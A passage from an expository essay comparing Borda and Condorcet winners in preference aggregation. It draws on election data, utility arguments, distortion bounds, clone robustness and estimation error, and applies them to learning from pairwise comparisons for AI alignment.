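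In 1926, Joseph Baldwin described a slower version of Nanson's rule that removes only the lowest-scoring option in each round. The lowest score is never above average, so this version can't remove a Condorcet winner either. A learner that has estimated the whole preference matrix can apply any of these rules without running more duels, because every round uses entries of the same matrix.

### How often do the winners coincide?

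Random rankings provide a baseline. Under impartial culture, we can calculate the rate exactly for three options and a very large number of voters. The margins between the options then behave like three correlated normal variables. For option a to be both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, these variables must satisfy four linear inequalities: a beats b, a beats c, and the Borda score of a is higher than each of the other two. The probability of this is

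1/2 − [arcsin(1/3) + arccos(√2/3)]/(2π) ≈ 0.274.

The same is true of b and c, so one option wins by both definitions with probability 0.822. A Condorcet winner exists with probability 0.912, so when there is one, the Borda count picks it about 90 per cent of the time.

The two winners agree more often in political elections. Fox and Bruyns examined 421 American ranked-choice elections held between 2004 and 2023, of which 419 had a Condorcet winner. Many voters had ranked only some of the candidates, so they tried several ways of counting incomplete ballots. The averaged Borda count splits the leftover points equally among unranked candidates. This gives each of them half a win against every other unranked candidate, so the count matches the average over duels. Its winner differed from the Condorcet winner in 13 elections, or 3.1 per cent. The rates for the other four versions ranged from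 2.6 to 5.5 per cent.

In 228 of these elections, the easy cases, one candidate had a majority of first-place votes, and the averaged count picked someone else only once. In the other 191 elections with a Condorcet winner, it picked someone else 12 times, or about 6 per cent. Fox and Bruyns acknowledge that people voting under the instant-runoff rule might have filled in their ballots differently if the Borda count had decided the result.

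The one majority favourite to lose under the averaged count was Sarah Vance, a Republican who ran against two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant, for a seat in the Alaska House in 2022. Vance was the first choice of 52 per cent of the voters. The ballots give these head-to-head results:

- Vance beat Flora by 608 votes
- Vance beat Bryant by 2,873 votes
- Flora beat Bryant by 4,274 votes

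Vance's margins add up to 3,481. Flora's add up to 3,666, because his large win over Bryant outweighs his narrow loss to Vance. The T-shirt example has the same pattern, but here the Borda scores are almost equal, at 0.596 for Flora and 0.591 for Vance.

The two winners also differed in the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York. Donovan Richards beat Elizabeth Crowley by 1,069 votes out of about 195,000, but Crowley beat the third candidate by 66,046 votes, while Richards beat that candidate by 60,329. Crowley wins under all five versions of the Borda count.

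For matrices sampled from 136 search rankers, by contrast, *Copeland Dueling Bandits* reports that the Borda winner was also a Copeland winner in only 51 per cent of cases. In 78 per cent, it was one of the options that the von Neumann lottery could draw. In 95 per cent, it was the random-walk winner, the option that a random process visits most often as it moves between options according to their chances of winning.

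Many of the sampled matrices have no Condorcet winner, and the published figures do not separate these from the rest, so the 51 per cent figure is not the rate at which Borda and Condorcet winners agree. All the matrices also come from the same 136 rankers and the same model of how users click, so despite their large number they are weak evidence about other collections of rankers.

Jamieson and colleagues compare the two winners directly on one set of search data, MQ2008, with a ranker for each of its 46 features. The Condorcet winner there has the second-highest Borda score, so the two winners are far closer in rank than in the most extreme examples.

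## When does the Borda winner reflect preferences better?

The usual defence of the Borda winner is that it accounts for the size of every win. Jamieson and colleagues used this argument when they said that design b should win the T-shirt contest. In their view, c is only marginally better than each of its rivals, whereas customers strongly prefer b to d and e and only marginally prefer c to b.

This treats the probability that one design beats another as a measure of how much better it is. But quite different groups of customers can produce the same share of wins.

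### Who could have produced the T-shirt table?

Design c is the favourite of 51 of the hundred customers whose firm rankings gave the table earlier, and the other 49 like it least. The split is the same in any other set of firm rankings that fits the table, because everyone ranks b above d and e, so the 51 who prefer c to b also prefer it to d and e, and nobody else does.

The table can also come from customers who all like c best on a real shirt, as in the earlier example of the dark photograph. In that case, printing b would give every customer their second choice.

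Single duels from anonymous customers can't distinguish these cases, but asking each customer about several pairs would help. A customer with a firm ranking who prefers c to b will always prefer c to d as well, while one who guesses will often contradict herself.

### The same ballots with different utilities

Even the full rankings don't settle which design is better, because they leave out how much each customer cares. Let a customer's utility for a design be a number for how much she gains from it. Both cases below fit the same hundred ballots, as long as d and e get suitably low values:

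| | Value to the 51 who rank c first | Value to the 49 who rank c last | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: b** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.949 |
| **Case 1: c** | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| **Case 2: b** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.149 |
| **Case 2: c** | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |

In case 1, the supporters of c hardly mind getting b. In case 2, they love c, and the other customers don't care much for any of the designs. Both cases give the same preference matrix, so no rule that uses only comparisons can pick the better design in both.

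Printing b instead of c lowers the utility of the 51 customers by an average of L and raises that of the other 49 by an average of G. Design b has the higher mean utility if 0.49G is greater than 0.51L, so L must be less than about 96 per cent of G. L is the drop from first choice to second for the supporters of c, while G is the full rise from last choice to first for the others. If everyone's utilities run from 0 for their last choice to 1 for their first, c has the higher mean utility only if its supporters value b at less than about 0.04 on average.

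So b is the better guess for a designer who has only these rankings and no reason to think one group cares more than the other. This argument for b is better than one that treats 0.51 as a slight preference. But designers often know more than the rankings. If customers buy a shirt only when the shop prints their favourite, the shop sells 51 shirts if it prints c and 49 if it prints b, so it should print c.

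### When does a large share mean a strong preference?

Every customer might prefer b to d just because the stitching is neater. Then b would win every duel with d, although nobody would mind getting d instead. We can infer strength of preference from shares only if we make an assumption about how people choose or how their utilities are spaced.

People may choose more consistently when they care more. In the simplest version, a person picks i over j with probability 1/2 + k(u(i) − u(j)), where u is her utility and k is a constant. Averaged over everyone, the margin of i over j is k times the difference between the two options' mean utilities. The option with the highest mean utility therefore has the highest Borda score and beats every other option, which makes it the Condorcet winner too. Under this assumption, there is no reason to choose one target over the other, and the T-shirt table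 could not occur.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works only if the relationship is a straight line. If the chance of picking i follows a curve instead, two populations can have the same shares of wins but different mean utilities, even with only two options.

For people with firm rankings, it is more natural to assume that each step down the ranking lowers utility by the same amount. If that amount is also the same for all customers, total utility is the Borda count, apart from the choice of scale. With values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four places, b has a mean utility of 2.49 and c has 1.53. The Borda winner, b, is therefore the better choice here, even though a majority puts c first.

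The steps only need to be equal on average. If each customer's four utilities were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, her first to fourth choices would have average utilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected mean utility would be 0.70 for b and 0.51 for c.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general formula for the Borda score when each person picks the option she values more. An option's score is the share of options that a person values less, averaged over people, with ties counting half. The score therefore replaces each utility with a position in a ranking. If a person finds most options middling and only a few very good or very bad, small differences in the middle change the position a lot, while large differences at the ends hardly matter. The Borda score then gives too little weight to strong likes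 and dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can hurt a minority with a lot at stake, but also that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Sensitivity to strength of preference also matters in a long dispute about voting rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow required that a group's choice between two options depend only on how voters rank those two. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) objects that this makes a rule insensitive to how strongly voters feel, and proposes a weaker condition. The Borda count also uses the number of other options a voter places between the two. That number is only a rough guide to strength of preference, and it changes when the list of options changes.

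### Can a majority overrule the choice?

If the shop prints b, 51% of customers would vote to replace it with c, and no other design can win a majority against c. This is the main argument for the Condorcet winner, and it doesn't require assuming anything about utilities or comparing one person's gain with another's loss. The argument matters most when the voters can reopen the decision, as the fellows of Christ Church did after Dodgson's election.

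Under a weaker requirement, the majority criterion, an option must win if more than half the voters rank it first. Any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner satisfies this criterion. The Borda count does not, as the T-shirt ballots show, which is reason enough for anyone who accepts the criterion to reject the Borda count.

Defenders of the Borda count reply that a bare majority with a mild preference should not always prevail over everyone else. Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda rule favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support. All hundred customers put b first or second, while 49 put c last. Because c gives 49 people nothing, someone who cares about the worst-off customers could prefer b in both utility cases above, even though its mean utility is lower in case 2.

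But a last place doesn't always mean that an option is bad. The 49 customers might, for example, value b at 1 and c at 0.95. Halpern and colleagues also mention a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The Condorcet winner also isn't always the divisive option. When voters judge candidates on a scale from left to right, the Condorcet winner is the middle voter's favourite and may have very few first places.

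The mathematician Donald Saari has made the most sustained case for Borda. Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, argues that only the Borda count both captures what voters intend and helps groups reach a consensus. An earlier article by Saari (1999) calls the Condorcet winner "seriously flawed". One of his main arguments is about votes that should cancel out. Start with three voters:

- 2 voters rank the options y, x, z
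- 1 voter ranks them x, y, z

Option y is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner. Six more voters then join, two with each of the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Among these six, every option is first twice, second twice and last twice, so they seem to give no reason to favour any option. They add six points to each option's Borda total, so y still wins the Borda count, with 11 points to 10 for x and 6 for z. But x now beats both y and z by five votes to four, so x has become the Condorcet winner. In Saari's view, a balanced group of voters should not be able to change the result.

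The reply is that the six new voters are balanced among the three options, but four of them prefer x to y. Someone who thinks the choice between x and y should depend on how many people prefer each has no reason to ignore those four. So the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already accept that a majority cycle amounts to a three-way tie.

### Which winner has the higher total utility?

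Someone who cares about total utility can drop the requirement of majority support and ask which winner usually has the higher total. Ranking options by total or mean utility gives the same order, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of mean utilities if people's deviations from each option's mean utility are independent across options and have the same distribution, such as a normal distribution. These deviations come from "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a person's choice but that the learner does not see, such as the person's income or mood.

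However, this condition gives no reason to prefer the Borda winner to the Condorcet winner. It makes p(i,j) depend only on the difference between the mean utilities of i and j, which is a hidden-score model. The option with the highest mean utility is therefore also the Condorcet winner.

Borda scores can rank options differently from mean utility if opinions vary more about some options than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated this with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option x below 0.8 is worth x to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth 2x to half the people and nothing to the rest, so its mean utility is still x, and option 1 is the best on average. When they fitted a single score per option to the simulated comparisons, the scores closely followed the Borda scores instead of the mean utilities. The Borda scores work out to 0.55 for option 1 and almost 0.9 for options just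 below 0.8. Yet no majority prefers any other option to option 1, which ties with those below 0.8 and beats the other divisive ones with probability 0.75.

They also prove that the Borda order can be wrong even when the majority in every duel prefers the option with higher mean utility. Case 2 of the T-shirt example is an instance of this if d is worth slightly more than e on average. Design c has the highest mean utility and wins all its duels, but b has the highest Borda score.

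The Borda and Condorcet winners can also both fail to reflect preferences well. In another example from the same paper, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on customers' choices between responses. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out helps them slightly but greatly harms the minority who need the grant. With only two options, the Borda winner is the one the majority prefers, so the Borda count adds no information about how much the minority cares.

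Comparisons alone cannot always identify the best option, so researchers ask how bad a rule's choice can be. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible mean utility to the mean utility of the option the rule chooses. If the distortion is 3, the chosen option always has at least a third of the highest possible mean utility.

If people rank options exactly by their own utilities, both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner can be very bad in the worst case. Suppose three equal groups of voters have x, y and z as their favourites, and all of them rank w second. Option w beats each of the others with probability 2/3 and is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. But if voters care only about their favourites, w is worth nothing to anyone, so the distortion is infinite even though each voter's utilities add up to the same total.

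Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get finite limits by letting people make mistakes. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows her own Bradley–Terry model, with a number β that sets how consistent her choices are. At β = 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time. Writing U(i) for the mean utility of option i, they show that every margin satisfies a simple limit, which at β = 5 is roughly

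p(i,j) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 U(i) − 0.493 U(j).

Let i be the Condorcet winner and j any other option. The left side is positive, so U(j) is less than 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times U(i). The Condorcet winner therefore provides at least 39 per cent of the best possible mean utility. Gölz and colleagues prove the same guarantee for the von Neumann winner, which exists even when there is no Condorcet winner.

The Borda winner may lose to the best option, so bounding its distortion takes two steps. Its score is at least 1/2, so the average option is worth at most 2.53 times as much as the Borda winner. Comparing the Borda winner's score with the best option's then multiplies the bound by 2.53 again, to 6.4. The true worst case may be lower, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always above the von Neumann winner's. For large β, the Borda winner's distortion is at least about β, while the von Neumann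 winner's is about β/2.

No rule can do better than the von Neumann winner if there are many options and each person judges only one pair. The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. At β = 5, suppose about 9 per cent of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.04. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, so the results don't reveal which option is special, even though its mean utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

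A different way to limit the damage is to assume that voters care about one another. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, study voters who give some weight to the average utility of everyone and the rest to their own. Suppose each voter gives weight g to the average, and a share q of them prefer option i to option j. Adding up what those voters' choices imply shows that

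U(j)/U(i) ≤ 1 + (1 − g)/(gq).

For a Condorcet winner, q is above 1/2, so with g = 1/2 the ratio is below 3 regardless of the number of options. For a Borda winner, q can be as low as 1/K, which raises the limit on the ratio to 1 + K, or 101 for a hundred options. Flanigan and colleagues likewise find that the Borda rule's distortion grows in proportion to the number of options, while that of the Copeland rule, which picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, does not.

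The Condorcet winner does better on these guarantees, contrary to what the T-shirt argument would suggest. But they concern the worst case, and in case 1 the Borda winner was nearly twice as good. The limits of Gölz and colleagues also grow with β, so they become useless as choices become fully consistent. A designer who cares about total utility would probably gain more from asking better questions than from changing the rule. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to identify the mix of tastes in a population. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

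### What if one option really is the best?

So far voters have disagreed about tastes, but sometimes they are trying to answer a question that has a right answer, as when annotators judge which of several explanations of a bug is correct. Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the right answer than choosing the option that beats all others by a majority. Condorcet had thought that this option was the most likely to be the best.

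Suppose each voter judges every pair and is right with probability q, which is above 1/2 and the same for all pairs. Let the lead of i over j be the number of voters who choose i minus the number who choose j, and let r = (1 − q)/q. If we thought beforehand that either option was equally likely to be better, the probability that i is truly better than j is

1 / (1 + r^lead).

If the pairs are independent, the chance that i is better than every other option is proportional to the product of these terms over those options.

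When voters are barely better than chance, r is just below 1, and we can write it as e^(−t) with t close to 0. The logarithm of each term is then approximately −log 2 + (t/2) × lead. Summing over all rivals gives a constant plus t/2 times the total lead of i. The total lead is twice the Borda count minus a constant, so the option with the highest Borda count is the most likely to be the best. A vote for i over a weak rival therefore counts as much as a vote for i over a strong one.

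When voters are very reliable, r is close to 0. Any positive lead then makes its term almost 1, so a large win counts barely more than a narrow one. A negative lead makes its term very small. The Condorcet winner has no negative leads, so it is the best guess.

This derivation follows Elkind and Shah's *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*. It treats the pairs as independent, so the truth itself can contain cycles. They say that Young seems to have used this model in his calculations although he meant to study a true ranking, and that his analysis "appears to be flawed". They credit Ariel Procaccia and colleagues with correcting it. The Borda result still holds when the truth is a ranking. For reliable voters, Young favoured the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. The corrected rules choose the option whose defeats have the smallest total size, or the option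 at the top of the ranking that disagrees with the fewest votes. All three rules pick the Condorcet winner if there is one.

We can apply both versions to the hundred T-shirt ballots, imagining that one design really is the best:

- If the pairs are independent, b is a better guess than c when q is below 0.594, and c is better above that.
- If there must be a true ranking, the cut-off is 0.576.

The majority side received 413 of the 600 pairwise votes, which suggests a q of about 0.69. At that value, c is three to four times as likely as b to be the best. However, the model fits these ballots badly. Voters who are equally reliable on every pair would not split 100 to 0 between b and d but 51 to 49 between c and b, so differences in taste explain the ballots better.

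The Borda count also loses its advantage as votes accumulate, because Young's argument is about what to guess from a small number of votes. With 200 customers and the same shares, the leads double and the first cut-off falls from 0.594 to 0.548. If there is a true ranking and voters are equally reliable on every pair, the true preference matrix satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are both the option at the top of the true ranking.

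Even then, the choice of rule often makes no difference. Elkind and Shah simulated elections with five or seven voters and five or seven options, at ten levels of noise. In more than 80 per cent of these elections, the same option was the best guess no matter how reliable the voters were.

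## How does the Borda winner depend on the other options?

An option's Borda score is its average chance of beating the other options. If those options change, the score can change too, even if nobody's preferences do. Adding or removing a weak option can therefore change which of two stronger ones wins.

Suppose that 60 per cent of customers rank three options a, b, c and the other 40 per cent rank them b, c, a:

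| | against a | against b | against c | Borda score | Score without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **b** | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **c** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | – |

The Borda winner is b. Everybody ranks c below b, but if the shop withdraws c, a wins by 60 to 40.

Adding a third option k changes the difference between the total scores of i and j, (K−1)(s(i) − s(j)), by p(i,k) − p(j,k). In the example, a leads b by 0.2 in their own duels. Adding c changes this difference by 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so b leads by 0.2 in total, or 0.1 on average. If i and j do equally well against k, adding k does not affect their order. With ballots, the change is the share of voters who rank i, k, j in that order minus the share who rank j, k, i, so only voters who place k between i and j affect the difference.

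Option a is the Condorcet winner, and it remains so if the shop withdraws b or c, because its other duels don't change. Adding an option changes this only if the new option beats or ties a.

The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a group's choice between two options depend only on how voters rank those two. Choosing the Condorcet winner satisfies this condition, but only when a Condorcet winner exists. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, a rule that picks x from all three and follows the majority between any two must switch to z when y is removed. The same problem arises if the rule picks y or z, so no such rule is independent of the losing options in a majority cycle.

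### Copies of an option

In voting theory, options are clones if no voter ranks another option between them. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, trace this idea to a 1987 article by Nicolaus Tideman, but they define clones by how similar the options are, because a learner sees duels, not full rankings. In the example, b and c are clones by the voting definition, since nobody ranks a between them. Option c might be design b with a small printing flaw that everyone notices. A supporter of b who expects it to lose to a by 60 to 40 could then enter the flawed copy and make b the Borda winner.

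Adding identical copies of an option also affects the scores. If there are n copies of c, a still scores 0.6, while b scores (0.4 + n)/(1 + n), which is 0.7 with one copy, 0.8 with two and about 0.95 with ten. In general, another copy of k raises i's score if i's chance of beating k is higher than i's current score. Near-copies of a weak option therefore help the options that beat it most reliably. Identical copies of b lower b's score because they split their duels with one another evenly. With four copies of b and one of c, each b scores 0.58 and a is the Borda winner again.

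Procaccia and colleagues give an example with no Condorcet winner. Three groups make up 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the population, and each follows its own Bradley–Terry model. Overall, option x beats y with probability 0.64, y beats z with 0.64, and z beats x with 0.55. The Borda scores are about 0.54 for x, 0.50 for y and 0.46 for z. Adding an exact copy of z lowers x's score to 0.51 and raises y's to 0.55, so y becomes the Borda winner.

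Copies can also cause trouble for the other targets, but the effects are milder. An exact copy of a Condorcet winner ties with it, so no option beats every other and there is strictly no Condorcet winner. If the copy is very slightly better, it becomes the Condorcet winner instead. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect the von Neumann winner, but that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. For instance, if the lottery always draws a, and a near-copy beats a with probability 0.501 and does just as well against everything else, the lottery will always draw the copy instead. A user would hardly notice that change, whereas a copy of c can switch the Borda winner between two quite different options.

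A language model can produce hundreds of options with less effort than it takes to add a candidate to an election. Halpern and colleagues explain that its answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few main ones, so the same answer appears many times with different wording, order or length. The number of variants depends partly on how the company samples and filters the answers, which has nothing to do with what people prefer. Exact copies are easy to merge, but it is harder to define what counts as a near-copy. The set of options can also change when the company updates its model. If a, b and c were answers and the new model no longer produced c, a would replace b as the Borda winner.

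This matters in practice because common ways of training on comparisons act like a Borda count even when their designers did not mean to choose a voting rule, as An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-copies by using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained a network on the annotators' comparisons to score the descriptions. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score in the original data, but those about art did after the researchers added near-copies. They built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they say it doesn't tell us how common near-copies are in real data.

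### Weighted Borda scores

The ordinary Borda score gives every opponent the same weight. More generally, we can draw opponents from any distribution. If w(j) is the chance of drawing option j, the weighted Borda score of i is

s_w(i) = Σ w(j) p(i,j), where the sum runs over all options and p(i,i) counts as 1/2.

Adding copies of an option to an equally weighted field amounts to giving that option more weight. In the example, the weighted score of a minus that of b is 0.1w(a) + 0.1w(b) − 0.4w(c). Because the weights add up to 1, a wins whenever c has less than a fifth of the weight:

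| Weights of a, b and c | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 | b |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.26 | a and b tie |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | a |

No weights can make c the winner, since b does at least as well against every opponent. In the T-shirt example, the Condorcet winner has the higher weighted score only if the two weakest designs, d and e, together have less than 2 per cent of the weight.

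More data does not correct a badly chosen field. Suppose a learner draws its opponents evenly from a, b and c, but the customers it serves would otherwise get c only one time in ten, as in the last row of the table. Random error shrinks as the duels accumulate, so the learner becomes more and more certain that b is best, although a has the higher score against what customers would actually get. A designer can fix this by recording the opponent in every duel. The learner can then estimate each p(i,j) separately and recalculate the scores with other weights, as long as it has seen enough duels with each opponent that matters. If it keeps only each option's total number of wins, the original field is built into the result. (Data in which some pairs appear more often than others raise a similar problem.)

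If one option does at least as well as all the others against every opponent, it has the highest weighted score under any weights, so the choice of opponents doesn't matter. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, call this assumption the general identifiability condition. It is weaker than strong stochastic transitivity because it does not restrict the order of the remaining options, which may form a cycle.

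Suk and Agarwal use weighted scores to study learning when users' preferences change over time. Equal weights give the ordinary Borda score. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, c, option i scores p(i,c). This is 1/2 for c itself and less for every other option, so c has the highest score. Option i falls short of that score by 1/2 − p(i,c) = p(c,i) − 1/2, which is its regret when the target is the Condorcet winner, so the same kind of analysis covers both targets.

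The learner doesn't know which option should have all the weight, and this option may change without warning. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm therefore tracks K fields at once, each consisting of a single opponent. It doesn't need to track mixed fields, because the weighted score is linear in the weights, so an option's largest shortfall always occurs against a single opponent. Under their condition, the guarantee improves on earlier ones when there are many options, or when the Condorcet winner changes often but most of the changes hardly affect performance. The weights are a tool for bounding regret, and the result is not evidence that one field reflects preferences better than another.

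### Weights that allow for near-copies

Procaccia and colleagues propose a particular set of weights. They place each option at a point in a space where similar options are close together. For text, the coordinates can come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a passage. An option's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other option.

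In their illustration, the space is a unit square with options at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third option, at (0.9,1), reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The two together have 0.42 instead of 0.375, and the other weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the other weights change.

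The training method then multiplies each pair's contribution by the weights of both options. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the resulting scores rank the options by their weighted Borda scores. They also prove that, for any chosen amount, adding a close enough copy changes each existing option's score by no more than that amount. In the Paris experiment, the average scores for food, art and romance stayed roughly the same after they added the near-copies.

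The proof assumes that each person values similar options almost equally and chooses almost at random between two that are nearly identical. It doesn't cover the flawed T-shirt, because every customer notices the flaw and always chooses b over c. Even if the method treated b and c as near-copies, with weights of 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c, b would still win with a score of 0.575 to a's 0.55.

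The weights also depend on how the designer represents the options. Halpern and colleagues point out that the designer no longer has to detect duplicates but has to decide which answers count as close. Another drawback is that a nonsensical answer far from all the others would get a large weight, and the method would then favour the options that beat that answer most reliably.

### Can the other options show how strongly people feel?

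We can defend the Borda count by arguing that c is relevant to the choice between a and b. The 60 per cent who prefer a to b rank them next to each other, but the 40 per cent who prefer b put c in between, which suggests that the smaller group cares more about the difference.

Maskin shows that this inference is valid if, before we see a voter's ranking, any three utilities are equally likely to belong to the three options in any order. The expected gap between her utilities for a and b is then larger when she ranks c between them, because the gap is the whole distance from her highest utility to her lowest rather than only part of it. With utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier T-shirt calculation, b has an expected mean utility of 0.6, and a has 0.55.

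Maskin therefore proposes a weaker version of Arrow's condition. Two sets of ballots must give the same order of i and j if every voter orders i and j the same way in both and ranks the same number of options between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because a voter who ranks i above j with m options between them gives i m + 1 more points than j, wherever she ranks the rest.

The weaker condition still rules out one familiar kind of spoiler. In Maskin's example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump has the most first places, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Rubio last, Kasich would have had the most. The Borda count puts Kasich ahead of Trump by the same number of points either way, because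 no voter ranks Rubio between them.

But c is a different kind of spoiler. Maskin treats an option that does not run as if everybody ranked it last. In the T-shirt shop, this changes the 40 per cent's ranking from b, c, a to b, a, c, and a wins by 0.8 to 0.7. The weaker condition allows the result to change because c is no longer between b and a. It protects a candidate from a rival who takes away first-place rankings, but not from one ranked just behind a competitor.

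Maskin also proves that, among rules that turn complete rankings into a group ranking, only the Borda count satisfies the weaker condition together with several others that most common rules meet. These include treating all voters and all options alike, and requiring that if separate groups of voters all produce the same ranking without ties, its top option also comes first when the groups are combined. This last requirement is essential, since Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules for three options that satisfy the weaker condition and treat voters and options alike. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by adding a requirement that small changes in preferences do not affect the outcome too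 much.

The argument about strength of preference is much weaker when some options are near-copies of others. If c is b with a printing flaw, anyone who prefers b to a will probably rank c between them, even if she barely cares whether she gets a or b. Maskin responds to the worry that some options differ in known ways by saying that a society choosing a rule in advance doesn't yet know what the options will be. But a company that generates its options with a language model knows in advance that many will be near-copies, so this answer doesn't help it much.

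If the position of c is informative, the designer can still use that information after c goes out of stock, because withdrawing c doesn't change how much anyone likes a or b. She can include c when calculating the scores but choose only between a and b, and b would still win.

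## Which winner is more robust to estimation error?

A learner has only estimates of the true preference matrix, and errors in them can make the wrong option look like the winner. Jamieson and colleagues argue that the Borda winner is more robust to such errors, for instance when a small sample of a population votes on each pair. They write that the Condorcet winner, unlike the Borda winner, is sensitive to any entry in its row close to 1/2. Their evidence is the T-shirt example, in which c beats every rival with probability only 0.51.

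The claim is true of that example but not in general. Whether it holds depends on the Condorcet winner's smallest margin of victory, the Borda winner's lead over the runner-up, and the number of options.

### How much error can each winner withstand?

Suppose every estimated entry is within η of its true value. A Condorcet winner whose smallest margin is greater than η still beats every rival in the estimated matrix, because none of its entries can fall to 1/2.

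A Borda score is an average of K−1 entries, so it is also off by at most η. But errors can lower the winner's score and raise a rival's at the same time, so the Borda winner is safe only if its lead over the runner-up is greater than 2η. Both limits are exact, since slightly larger errors in the wrong places can change the winner.

In the T-shirt table, the Condorcet winner withstands errors below 0.01 and the Borda winner withstands errors below 0.16. It is easy to construct a case in which the order is reversed. Take three designs:

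| | against b | against c | against d | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b** | – | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| **c** | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| **d** | 0.22 | 0.4 | – | 0.31 |

Here c is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. Errors below 0.1 don't change the Condorcet winner, but c leads in Borda score by only 0.01, so errors must be below 0.005 to guarantee that it stays the Borda winner.

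We can also count how many answers must change to alter the result, assuming 100 duels per pair whose results match the true probabilities exactly. In the T-shirt contest, changing two of the 600 answers makes b the Condorcet winner instead of c, while it takes 49 changes to make c the Borda winner instead of b. With the three designs, changing two of the 300 answers makes b the Borda winner, but it takes 11 changes to make b beat c.

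### Random errors and averaging

Sampling errors don't usually all push in the most harmful direction, and this is where averaging helps. With n independent duels per pair, the estimate of a single entry has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of at most 1/(2√n). The standard error of a Borda score is

√(Σ p(i,j)(1 − p(i,j)) / n) / (K−1), which is at most 1/(2√(n(K−1))).

With 100 duels per pair, the standard error of a single estimated win probability is at most 0.05. For a Borda score, which averages an option's win probabilities against all the others, it is at most 0.029 with four options and 0.005 with 101.

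With n duels per pair, each option takes part in n(K−1) duels, so its Borda score becomes more precise as the number of options K grows. If the total number of duels is fixed instead, adding options makes the score less precise, because each option takes part in fewer duels. Even then, a learner can estimate Borda scores from very little data about each pair. One duel for each of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred options gives every score a standard error of about 0.05. In the same data, a Condorcet winner that beats each rival with probability 0.6 would have almost no chance of winning all 99 of its duels.

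The learner has to compare scores to find the winner, so the size of the differences matters too. Suppose each pair of the K options is compared n times, c beats every rival by the same small margin m, and the rivals are evenly matched. Then c's margin in any duel is 2m√n standard errors, and its lead over any rival in Borda score is m√(2Kn) standard errors. Measured this way, the Borda lead is √(K/2) times as large as the duel margin, or 5 times for fifty options.

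When c beats each of its nine rivals with probability 0.55 and each pair duels 100 times, c wins a majority against all nine only 16 per cent of the time, but it has the highest estimated Borda score more than 90 per cent of the time. In the worst case, however, c withstands larger errors as the Condorcet winner (up to 0.05) than as the Borda winner (up to 0.028).

Averaging can also make the comparison less reliable. Suppose two options do equally well against every other option, with nearly even odds in each duel, and differ only in their duel with each other. Comparing their Borda scores then adds noise from the other duels but no information. Measured in standard errors, the Borda lead is now smaller than the direct margin by the same factor of √(K/2).

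Real data can be closer to this second case. In two search datasets, Jamieson and colleagues found that duels with a few well-chosen opponents were enough to show that the Borda winner was ahead of another ranker. Most of the other duels contributed little to the difference.

### Two tests with a hundred duels per pair

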